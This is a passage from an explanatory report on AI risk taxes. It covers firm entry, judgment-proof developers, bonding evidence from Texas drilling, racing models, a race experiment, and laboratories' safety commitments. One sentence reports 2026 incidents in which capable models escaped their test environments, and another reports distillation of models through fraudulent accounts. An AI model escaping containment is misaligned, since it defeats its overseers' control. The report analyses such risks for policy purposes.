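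The effect on risk also depends on where the harm comes from. After the third developer leaves, the two leaders each increase their work from 21.1 to 22.5 units, together replacing a fifth of the 14.1 units it would have done. If each unit of work adds risk, total risk falls unless the departing developer's hazard per unit was less than a fifth of the leaders'. Losing even a fairly careful developer would then reduce total risk, because there would be less frontier work.

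If the danger comes only from the system that wins the race, the answer can reverse. Somebody still wins after the third developer leaves, so the risk is the average hazard of the possible winners, weighted by their chances of winning. The table gives both measures of risk when the leaders have a hazard of 1.

| Hazard of the developer that leaves | Risk if every unit of work adds to it | Risk if only the winner's system matters |
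|---|---|---|
| 3 (careless) | Falls from 84.4 to 45 | Falls from 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 (careful) | Falls from 49.2 to 45 | Rises from 0.875 to 1 |

Which developer a tax removes matters more if one laboratory will build a decisive system than if the harm will come from many separate accidents and misuses.

### New laboratories and their funding

Recent funding rounds don't suggest that cautious AI developers raise more or less money than less cautious ones. Three laboratories with very different plans for what they build and who may use it each raised about $2 billion in 2025. Safe Superintelligence, which says that building safe superintelligence is its only goal, did so in April. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, did so in July, and Reflection AI, which plans to build open-weight models, did so in October. A flat charge of $100 million would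 have taken about 5% of each round.

Two other new laboratories had less money. Advanced Machine Intelligence, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, raised about $1 billion in March 2026. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio started in June 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI, began with about $30 million from donors. If LawZero trained a model large enough to incur the $100 million charge, it would owe more than three times its starting funds. A flat charge is especially hard on a laboratory that has given up the chance of large profits for the sake of safety, because it can't offer donors the share of future profits that attracts investors.

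Among established developers, too, more funding doesn't reliably go with more caution. xAI is among the best-funded laboratories in the world, but it scored below Z.ai, a much smaller company, on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. A tax heavy enough to drive out xAI would drive out most other developers first.

These examples leave out the start-ups that investors turned down, some of which may have been careless, so they don't disprove the entry argument. But a famous founder can apparently raise $2 billion before selling much, and a tax would have to be very large to keep out a laboratory with that much funding.

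### Developers that could not pay for the harm

The best reason to expect developers with few assets to be careless is that they are judgment-proof, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986. A firm can lose no more than it owns, so it treats any larger harm as if it were only as large as its assets. It therefore takes too little care, and it also takes up dangerous activities that it would avoid if it had to pay damages in full.

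Suppose a training run has a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of harm, and a $50 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution prevents $500 million of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But a developer with $2 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it only half a percent of $2 billion, or $10 million, and the developer doesn't buy it. Developers buy the precaution only if they have more than $10 billion in assets. One with $50 billion, for example, saves $250 million.

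A large enough disaster would cost more than any AI company could pay. For scale, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) cites Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The table shows how much of each loss a developer could cover with everything it owned.

| Developer's assets | Share of a $125 billion disaster | Share of a $16 trillion disaster |
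|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 1.6% | 0.01% |
| $100 billion | 80% | 0.6% |

The richer developer has a much stronger financial reason than the poorer one to prevent a disaster the size of Katrina, but for a disaster the size of the pandemic, what either could lose is small compared with the harm. Keeping out poor developers therefore helps most with harms of up to perhaps a few hundred billion dollars. It helps less with the catastrophes that many advocates of a risk tax care about most, because the remaining firms couldn't pay for those either.

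Friedman's own proposal would make the other frontier companies pay whatever the company that caused a disaster could not, which would give them a reason to watch an entrant with little money closely. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, which Friedman suggests estimating from compute, parameters and AI revenue. Those are measures of size, so a small careless company would still owe little when a rival caused the disaster.

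A developer can't escape a tax due before training by going bankrupt after a disaster. But a developer that pays the tax and carries on has even less reason to be careful, unless buying the precaution lowers the tax. If the developer with $2 billion pays a $1 billion tax, it has only $1 billion left to lose, so the precaution is worth $5 million to it instead of $10 million.

### More liability and more small firms

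Lawmakers could make developers bear the cost of harm simply by holding them liable for it, but evidence from hazardous industries suggests that this can attract the wrong entrants. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied dangers such as workplace exposures that cause disease many years later. By the time the victims fall ill, the damages may be enormous, and the company has had years to arrange its affairs to avoid paying them.

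One way a company can avoid paying for harm is to hand the dangerous task to a separate small company. If workers later sue, the small company goes bankrupt and the parent keeps its assets. Ringleb and Wiggins tested for this with a regression analysis of how many small firms entered different parts of the American economy between 1967 and 1980. Liability for harm increased in the early 1970s, and the study links this change to a substantial rise in the number of small corporations entering risky sectors.

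Entry figures can't show that the new firms were less safe, or that avoiding liability was the only reason they appeared. Later evidence on pollution is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) compared accidental pollution releases under different state laws. It found that strict liability, which makes a polluter pay even if it wasn't negligent, reduced the number and severity of releases. But in states with strict liability, smaller firms were associated with more releases. Strict liability seems to have improved safety overall but to have worked less well on firms with the fewest assets to lose.

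### How Texas drove out small drillers

By contrast, Texas made its oil and gas producers show in advance that they could pay for environmental damage. A law passed in June 2001 required every producer to obtain a bond or similar guarantee. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to find out what happened to the firms, their wells and the environment.

The rule took effect in March 2002, but each firm had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence, in a month the state had assigned. Some firms therefore needed a bond months before others for reasons unrelated to their safety or finances, which made a careful comparison possible. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* shows that the rule raised the share of firms leaving the industry that year by roughly five to seven percentage points. A comparison with Louisiana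 gives 7.5 points, which makes a national slump an unlikely explanation.

Small firms made up nearly all the extra departures. In the table, each year runs from March to the following February, and revenue is in 2010 dollars.

| Firms by size | Annual revenue before the rule | Share leaving in 2001 | Share leaving in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | Under $27,000 | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | $27,000 to $86,000 | 9.9% | 22.1% |
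| Third fifth | $86,000 to $251,000 | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | $251,000 to $1.05 million | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | Over $1.05 million | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Environmental outcomes also improved. Firms that left the industry abandoned about 0.08 wells per lease they had operated before the rule and about 0.025 after it. Weighted by firm size, this rate fell 65% overall and 76% among the smallest 80% of firms. Violations of water-protection rules fell about 24%. Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of a well, fell 69% per active rig, or 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as the comparison.

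Small firms had been using bankruptcy as a kind of subsidy. In Boomhower's model, a firm that can avoid paying for damage by going bankrupt has lower expected costs, so it can drill sites that aren't worth drilling once the damage is counted. It can also outbid better firms for some sites that are worth drilling. The bond removed that advantage. Output from the smallest 80% of firms fell by about 5%, and Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

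Much of the work moved to other firms instead of stopping. Firms in the smallest three fifths normally transferred about 9% of their leases in a year, but transferred 15.6% in the year of the rule. For their most productive leases, the share rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. Through these transfers, safer firms took over the best sites in Texas. But Friedman warns that less scrupulous companies, including foreign competitors, could acquire the people and models of a failed AI laboratory.

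### A bill before the harm and a bill after it

One study found that making firms pay for harm went with more small firms in hazardous industries, while the other found that it went with fewer in Texas oil and gas. The results differ because of when the firms had to show they could pay. Lawsuits come after the harm, when a firm with no assets can go bankrupt, so greater liability makes it more attractive to do dangerous work through such a firm. Bonds are required before a firm can legally operate, which keeps out firms that can't obtain one.

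A risk tax has the same effect as the bond if developers must pay it before they train, but a tax on sales doesn't, because it falls due only after training. An exemption for small firms would let a laboratory move its riskiest work into a company small enough to qualify, bringing back the problem that Ringleb and Wiggins described.

According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers under the Texas rule based premiums on a driller's ability to pay for damage and its safety record. Careless drillers faced higher premiums, and those with the worst records left the industry. If Texas had charged every firm the same amount, small firms would still have left, but careless ones would have had less reason to leave first.

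Other evidence suggests that pricing by risk matters. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* examined 14 years of leaks from underground fuel tanks. During that time, one state closed its public clean-up fund and left tank owners to buy private insurance, and leaks fell by more than 20%. The owners already had tanks, so the drop mostly reflects a change in behaviour rather than in who entered.

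The drillers were also much smaller than frontier laboratories. Many of those that left Texas earned less than $100,000 a year, while a frontier laboratory may raise billions before its first sale. The smallest drillers are a better guide to how a charge would affect small AI projects, few of which do frontier work.

The rule also didn't solve the problem permanently. By April 2026, Texas had more than 12,000 orphaned wells, up 37% in a year, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026). A campaigner interviewed in the article blames the sale of old wells to ever smaller companies that can't afford to plug them. Checking firms when they enter does little if they can later transfer dangerous assets to a firm that couldn't have afforded to create them.

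A government may also be reluctant to collect the tax. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes regulators who decline to enforce clean-up laws against fragile gas and coal companies, apparently because a bankruptcy would leave taxpayers with the abandoned wells and mines. The underlying research used 20 years of bonding and production data for most onshore gas wells and coal mines. A government might hesitate to bankrupt an AI laboratory if nobody else would then guard its model weights. Collecting the tax before training would reduce this problem, because a laboratory that hasn't trained a model yet has no weights to guard.

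### Developers that disagree about the risk

Whether the threat of a bill keeps a developer out depends partly on its wealth and partly on how likely it thinks a disaster is. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) point out in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that even AI pioneers disagree about that likelihood. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers, while Yann LeCun has dismissed such concerns as overblown.

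The model has one developer and two periods. In the first, the developer can release its AI to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. In the second, it uses what it learned to decide whether to release the AI or withdraw it. The harm to society grows with the number of users, and the developer is at least as optimistic about that harm as the regulator. Real developers sometimes test this way. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Claude Mythos before any wider release.

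A tax equal to the harm actually done works perfectly in this model if the developer and the regulator hold the same beliefs. If the developer is more optimistic than the regulator, it expects a smaller bill and releases AI that the regulator would hold back. A developer that sees no risk at all expects to pay nothing, so the tax doesn't deter it.

The model has only one developer, so it doesn't directly show who would stay out of a race, but an invented example does. Suppose a release would earn $300 million and has a 1% chance of doing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million, so nobody should go ahead. The government will bill the developer for whatever harm it does. An optimist who believes the chance is only 0.1% expects to owe $50 million on average, and so would still go ahead.

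| Developer | Most it could pay | Chance of disaster it believes in | Bill it expects | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich and worried | $50 billion | 1% | $500 million | Stays out |
| Rich and optimistic | $50 billion | 0.1% | $50 million | Releases |
| Poor and worried | $5 billion | 1% | $50 million | Releases |
| Poor and optimistic | $5 billion | 0.1% | $5 million | Releases |

The tax keeps out only developers that take the danger seriously and could pay for the damage, which is close to the worst possible selection.

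An up-front tax of $500 million, based on the regulator's estimate, would keep out all four. But in the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, raising an up-front tax makes worried developers withdraw before optimistic ones. Developers in the model consider the harm they could suffer from a disaster when deciding whether to release their AI, and worried developers expect more of it.

Suppose two developers would each earn $800 million from a release. One puts its own expected loss from a disaster at $200 million, and the other, more optimistic, puts it at $20 million. A tax between $600 million and $780 million would keep out only the more worried developer. A higher tax would stop both, and a lower one would stop neither.

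A regulator could try to correct for this by charging optimistic developers more. Guerreiro and colleagues show that such a tax would give the right result if the regulator knew each developer's beliefs. But beliefs are private, and a developer could lower its bill by pretending to be worried. The regulator therefore has to set the same rate for every developer. This is good enough in the second period, because the regulator can charge nothing for AI it considers worth releasing and take all the revenue from AI it considers too harmful.

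The first period is harder because optimistic developers expect their tests to go well, so they test on more people than less optimistic developers do. A single tax rate that is right on average still leaves the most optimistic developers testing on too many people.

Limited liability adds to the problem. Guerreiro and colleagues model it by capping the tax in each period at the developer's revenue in that period, and they assume here that everyone agrees about the risk. A tax on actual harm then fails in both periods, because the developer ignores any damage above the cap. An up-front tax still leads to the right decision about the final release, because taking all the revenue removes the reason to go ahead. But it can lead to too much testing. When the cap applies, the tax on a test is smaller than the test's expected harm, so the developer tests on more people than the regulator would.

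Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that a regulator should limit how many people take part in the first test and then approve or forbid the full release. This approach works whatever the developer believes, and the cap on taxes doesn't weaken it. But the model leaves out any fixed cost of running a test. If a required test cost every developer $100 million, it would affect entry like a flat charge of that size, and the developer with the poorest odds would again leave first.

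## How taxed and untaxed developers change their speed and safety effort

Taxed developers that stay in the race can change how fast they work and how careful they are. An untaxed rival may do the same, because the tax changes how hard that rival has to work to win.

### A tax on one of two laboratories

The lottery contest from the entry calculation also shows what happens to speed when only one laboratory pays. Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize worth *V*, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total effort. Effort costs both of them 1 per unit until a government taxes one laboratory's effort at rate *t*. The taxed laboratory's chance of winning and the two efforts are then

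$$p_{\text{taxed}} = \frac{1}{2+t}, \qquad x_{\text{taxed}} = \frac{V}{(2+t)^2}, \qquad x_{\text{rival}} = \frac{(1+t)V}{(2+t)^2}$$

In this example, the taxed laboratory is the careful one, with a hazard of 0.1, and its untaxed rival has a hazard of 0.3. The table shows the effect of a 25% tax, with effort measured as a multiple of the prize.

| | No tax | 25% tax on the careful laboratory |
|---|---|---|
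| Careful laboratory's chance of winning | 50% | 44% |
| Careful laboratory's effort | 0.250 | 0.198 |
| Rival's effort | 0.250 | 0.247 |
| Risk if only the winner can cause a disaster | 0.200 | 0.211 |
| Risk if all effort is hazardous (times the prize) | 0.100 | 0.094 |

The careful laboratory cuts its effort by 21% when it is taxed. Its rival slows by about 1% rather than speeding up, because the contest is now less close and extra effort changes the odds less. A 20% tax on the careful laboratory's winnings would have exactly the same effect on both laboratories' effort.

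Whether the tax raises risk depends on where the danger comes from. If only the winning system can cause a disaster, the tax raises risk by about 6%, because the careless laboratory becomes more likely to win. If every unit of effort is hazardous, the tax lowers risk by about 6%, because both laboratories do less. The leakage rate is then negative, so the tax would lower risk however careless the rival was.

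The rival responds differently if the laboratories start out unequal. In the next table, the taxed laboratory again pays 1 per unit before a 25% tax, and the rival's cost varies.

| Rival's unit cost | Taxed laboratory's chance of winning, before and after | Change in its effort | Change in rival's effort | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (rival ahead) | 33% to 29% | −27% | −8% | −62% |
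| 1 (level) | 50% to 44% | −21% | −1% | −6% |
| 1.5 (rival behind) | 60% to 55% | −17% | +3% | 13% |
| 3 (rival far behind) | 75% to 71% | −11% | +11% | 31% |

A rival that is behind speeds up when the leader pays a tax, because the contest becomes closer and its effort counts for more. For a small tax, the leakage rate is

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{c_{\text{taxed}}}{c_{\text{rival}}}\right)$$

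where the *c*'s are the two unit costs. It therefore never reaches 50%, however far behind the rival is. In the market for sales, by comparison, one untaxed rival with an identical product replaced half of the lost output whatever its costs. If all effort is hazardous, a tax on the leader can backfire in this contest only when the hazard ratio is above 2, and against a rival with one and a half times the leader's costs the ratio would have to be about 8.

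All these figures hold each laboratory's care fixed, and fairly small changes in care could reverse them. In the example where only the winner matters, risk returns to 0.200 if the rival's hazard falls from 0.30 to 0.28, or if the taxed laboratory's hazard falls from 0.100 to 0.075.

### When dearer compute makes laboratories safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let laboratories choose their care as well as their speed. Each laboratory buys compute and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. Writing *y* for performance and *s* for safety, the production functions are

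$$y = B X_y^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, y^{-\theta}$$

where the *X*'s are the amounts of compute spent on each. *A* and *B* measure how productive that compute is, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow as a laboratory spends more. The term with θ makes a more capable system harder to keep safe, and a higher θ means that safety gets harder faster. Safety is measured in odds, so *s* = 4 means four chances in five that the laboratory doesn't cause a disaster.

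A laboratory's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner collects the prize only if there is no disaster, and a disaster imposes a loss *d* on every laboratory, so even a selfish laboratory has some reason to pay for safety.

With identical laboratories, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price of compute for everyone makes a safe outcome more likely exactly when

$$\theta > \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

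Suppose a laboratory multiplies its spending on speed and on safety by the same factor *f*. Its safety odds are then multiplied by *f* to the power α − θβ. If that exponent is negative, cutting both by the same proportion makes the laboratory safer.

Take α = β = 0.5, so the threshold is θ = 1, and start from safety odds of 4 to 1. If a tax makes the laboratory halve both kinds of spending, the chance of a safe outcome rises from 80% to 85% when θ is 2, stays at 80% when θ is 1, and falls to 77% when θ is 0.5. (In the full model the laboratory would also change how it divides its compute, so these numbers show only the direction.)

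A tax on everyone can therefore make each laboratory more dangerous if compute helps safety research more than rising capability hinders it. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which larger language models became harmless about as quickly as they became helpful, which would suggest a low value. The incidents of 2026, in which some of the most capable models escaped their test environments, suggest a higher one, but they are too few to settle it.

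### Taxing the leader, the follower or the careful side

The same model covers a price change for only one laboratory. Jensen and colleagues describe this change as a subsidy that halves the laboratory's compute price, but the results apply equally to taxes. If the half price is treated as the normal price, a laboratory that pays the full price is paying a 100% tax. Subsidising only the follower is then equivalent to taxing only the leader, and subsidising neither is equivalent to taxing both.

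In one set of results, one laboratory gets twice as much performance as the other from the same compute. When θ is high, taxing both laboratories is the safest of the four possible schemes, followed by taxing only the weaker one. When θ is somewhat lower, taxing only the weaker laboratory is the safest. Taxing only the leader is less safe in both cases because it narrows the gap between the laboratories, which gives both more reason to cut corners. When θ is low, the ranking can reverse if either laboratory could cause a disaster.

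This counts against a tax that exempts followers and supports one that falls on them, so it fits both the leakage argument and the entry argument. Large advantages also have different effects from small ones. If one laboratory's compute becomes cheap enough, its rival can barely compete, and the favored laboratory can shift from speed to safety until the chance of disaster is almost zero. But *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's plain summary of the research, warns that a small advantage can be worse than none, because the laboratory that is slightly behind may give up safety to catch up. A modest tax on one of two equal laboratories would create that kind of gap.

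In the model, a tax does less damage when it falls on the less careful developer, as the leakage argument suggests, but only if the difference in care is large. Suppose one laboratory correctly judges how hard safety is, the other underestimates it, and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the second laboratory thinks safety is trivially easy, taxing it is safer than taxing its careful rival. If it is only moderately overconfident, taxing the careful laboratory can be safer.

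More surprisingly, when two laboratories differ only in how much they fear a disaster, helping the more fearful one can lead to a less safe outcome than helping its bolder rival. This happens at every value of θ shown in an example where the fearful laboratory expects to lose twice as much from a disaster as the bolder one does. The bolder laboratory reacts more strongly to falling behind, so it cuts corners when its rival gets help, and the fearful laboratory may not be able to make up for this by spending more on safety. If the bolder laboratory gets the help instead, it has less need to cut corners, and the fearful one gives up less safety to keep pace than the bolder one would. In this example, it would be safer to tax the laboratory that fears disaster more.

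The result doesn't always hold. When Jensen and colleagues made safety compute ten times as productive and performance compute half as productive, helping the more fearful laboratory became the safer choice at high values of θ. A government would need to know a good deal about both laboratories to know which case applied.

The equations are too complicated to solve exactly, so a computer program searches for a point at which neither laboratory wants to change its spending. The researchers found that each claim held at many combinations of parameters, but they didn't prove it. The model doesn't let laboratories enter or leave the race, so it can't show what happens when a tax drives one out. Jensen concludes that changing prices doesn't look like an especially promising way to improve safety, and that payments tied to a laboratory's conduct would probably work much better.

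### When one of three laboratories slows down

A tax on one laboratory forces it to slow down, but a laboratory can also choose to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how rivals would respond if one did. Its model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical laboratories each choose what share of their compute to use for making models more capable. They always use 5% of their compute for safety and the rest to serve customers.

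Finishing sooner improves each of the three laboratories' odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. It also leaves less time to learn how to control the systems, and a catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys the value of all three. Each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds for the industry. As a result, the racing laboratories spend 50% of their compute on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe.

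If the three instead chose a single share to maximise their joint value, they would spend only 0.06% of their compute on capability research and take 69 months. The table shows the effects of one laboratory lowering its share to various levels, and of a common rule making all three do the same.

| Restrained laboratory's research share | Each rival's research share | Chance of catastrophe if one slows | Chance of catastrophe if all slow |
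|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% (the coordinated pace) | 35% | 57% | 6% |

When one laboratory almost stops, the other two each cut their research from 50% to 35%, so leakage is again negative. But the risk falls only to 57%, a drop that is about 27% of the improvement the common rule would bring.

When one laboratory slows down, its rivals gain one reason to slow down and another to speed up. Each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be patient. But the three-way race also becomes more like a two-way race, in which each month of lead changes the odds by more. Rivals respond to a slight slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is worth more than three times what a laboratory would be worth without it, and by speeding up if it is worth less. In Gan's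 main case, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so a slight slowdown causes no response and only a large one makes the others slow down.

The numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the importance of winning so that the laboratories choose 50%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The coordinated pace is also close to a halt, which no government is likely to order. If the common rule could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, it could at best lower the risk from 75% to 47%.

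The larger problem with applying the table to a risk tax is that all three laboratories are equally dangerous per unit of research, so shifting work between them can't move it toward a more or less dangerous developer. The restraint is also a fixed commitment, whereas a taxed laboratory would keep adjusting to its rivals. The smallest cut in the table is four fifths of a laboratory's research, and an ordinary tax would cut much less.

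The model shows that laboratories can undo some of the benefit of greater care by moving faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and laboratories kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Similarly, when Gan makes every laboratory devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, they race at a research share of 75% and the risk is still 54%. A tax that made laboratories more careful might therefore reduce risk by less than a calculation at constant speed would suggest.

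### What people did in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave under this kind of pressure. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each player played a company racing a competitor to develop a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between a safe option, which moved them one step forward, and an unsafe one, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

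The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. A winner who had chosen the unsafe option could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen that option, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The players were less sensitive to this risk than the researchers had predicted. From the second round on, they chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had also predicted that players who took bigger gambles in a separate task would choose the unsafe option more often, but these players did not. The researchers had registered both predictions in advance.

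The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied a rival's unsafe choices. When a player had just chosen the safe option and was at an average distance from the rival, seeing the rival choose the unsafe option multiplied the player's odds of choosing it too by about 1.8. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

Falling behind has a weaker effect, which depends on what both players had just done. The table shows the change in the odds of an unsafe choice for a player who is one step further behind, as estimated by the paper's most detailed statistical model.

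| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice |
|---|---|
| Both safe | +34% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | +8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | −16% |
| Both unsafe | −19% |

Only players who had been playing safely became more willing to take risks when they fell behind, and even for them the evidence is thin. In the case where both had played safely, the effect is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant when the model leaves out each player's first choice (*p* = 0.113). When the analysis doesn't separate the four cases, position has no clear effect.

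The first two rows are the closest parallel to a careful laboratory that has fallen behind because of a tax, and both suggest that it would take less care. But the players could win a bonus of at most £5 and had no staff, investors or regulators to answer to. The setback also hurt only the winner, so we can't tell from the game whether a player who worries about harming others would stay careful for longer. No player paid a tax. Players fell behind because of their own choices and their rival's, so it is hard to separate the effect of being behind from differences between the players who fall behind and those who don't.

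### Whether a careful laboratory would cut corners

A tax creates more pressure the further behind it puts a laboratory. The 25% tax in the two-laboratory contest cut effort by 21%. In Gan's model, a laboratory that did 21% less research throughout would finish about 1.3 months late over an 18-month period. Even if the 3% tax in Casar's bill applied to research instead of revenue, it would cut effort in the contest by about 3% and delay the laboratory by a few days. A month's delay might matter to two laboratories that are nearly level, but a few days probably wouldn't.

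The taxed laboratory would also have to become much less careful to outweigh the benefit of its doing less. In the contest where all effort is hazardous, its hazard would have to rise by 31%, from 0.100 to 0.131, to cancel the fall in risk. An 8% rise in its rival's hazard would be enough, because the rival starts out more dangerous and now does more of the work. The model by Jensen and colleagues suggests that the fearful laboratory gives up less safety under pressure than a bold one, so the bold one's reaction may be more important to watch.

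Anthropic, the laboratory with the highest score on the AI Safety Index, makes some of its caution conditional on being ahead. Its current Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, commits it to delay development if it has or will soon have a highly capable model (roughly, one that can automate AI research) and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

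If a tax made Anthropic lose its lead, that promise would therefore no longer apply. A second commitment might still apply. If every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay its own work until it does. But if an untaxed laboratory with weak safeguards caught up, neither commitment would require a delay. The policy says the company would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but its managers at the time would decide.

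### What laboratories say about slowing down alone

Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to stop training if it couldn't. In February 2026, the company dropped the pledge to stop training. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

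In its current policy, Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It worries that the least careful developers would set the pace, and says that a responsible developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

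A developer can drop a safety commitment without immediately becoming less careful. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing protections. It changed its plan for future models. For example, a demanding standard for protecting model weights from theft went from a commitment to a recommendation for the industry.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that safety work needed time to catch up. He committed Anthropic to one step on its own, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Limiting the pace of progress, by contrast, would require coordination between companies and help from governments. Amodei wrote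 that a coordinated slowdown would let developers spend time on safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

Later that month six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. As Gan points out, the accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

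Companies' actions are less clear-cut than their statements. OpenAI paused training for 11 days in the autumn without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission, and Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that the company has delayed training. Laboratories evidently can slow down alone for a while, but none of these cases shows that one would stay behind for long, as a permanent tax on it alone might require.

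Amodei also describes how losing the lead could make other companies less careful. Anthropic tries to make safe practices attractive enough that rivals copy them, partly by telling its new hires to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. This strategy works best for the leading company. A simulation in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) gives the idea some support. Unsafe development was much less common when connections were concentrated among a few developers than when all developers were equally connected, and the study suggests that influencing a minority of developers could change how the others behave. A tax that weakens an influential, careful laboratory could therefore reduce safety by more than the loss of that laboratory's own safety work, while the same tax on an influential but careless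 laboratory could improve safety.

All these statements come from companies with money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A rule that slows everyone equally would help preserve that lead, while a tax on Anthropic alone would reduce it. Anthropic would therefore have reason to prefer the common rule whether or not it would cut corners under the tax.

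## What untaxed developers gain or lose when the leaders slow down

When the leading laboratories slow down, an untaxed developer may slow down too, because much of its progress comes from copying them. Or it may speed up, because taxed laboratories that do less frontier work can leave more chips and researchers for others.

### How followers learn from leaders

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) estimates that China is roughly four to eight months behind the United States but would take about a year to catch up if American work stopped. Catching up would take longer than the lag because Chinese laboratories distil American models and use American algorithms. The group therefore argues that slowing American laboratories would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and less worth stealing.

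Distillation requires only access to the leader's model. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* reports Anthropic's later accusation that operators linked to Alibaba collected 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. These counts come from Anthropic, the company making the accusations.

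Followers can also copy methods without using the leader's model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Even without details, a leader's success shows followers that an idea works and is worth paying for. In his July 2026 podcast *Open models recap*, Nathan Lambert recalls a Moonshot engineer saying that it helps to be catching up instead of pushing the frontier.

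Released weights spread the leaders' progress further. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American start-up Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the later training of its first model, Inkling. This was legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid rivals to use their models this way. If the leading American developers slowed down, Chinese laboratories could therefore slow first and American start-ups afterwards.

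A thief who takes a model's weights gets all its abilities at once. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so racing ahead could give China the same abilities almost immediately. Slowing down while improving security could even lengthen the American lead, though a tax would take money that companies could have spent on that security.

### How much followers depend on distillation

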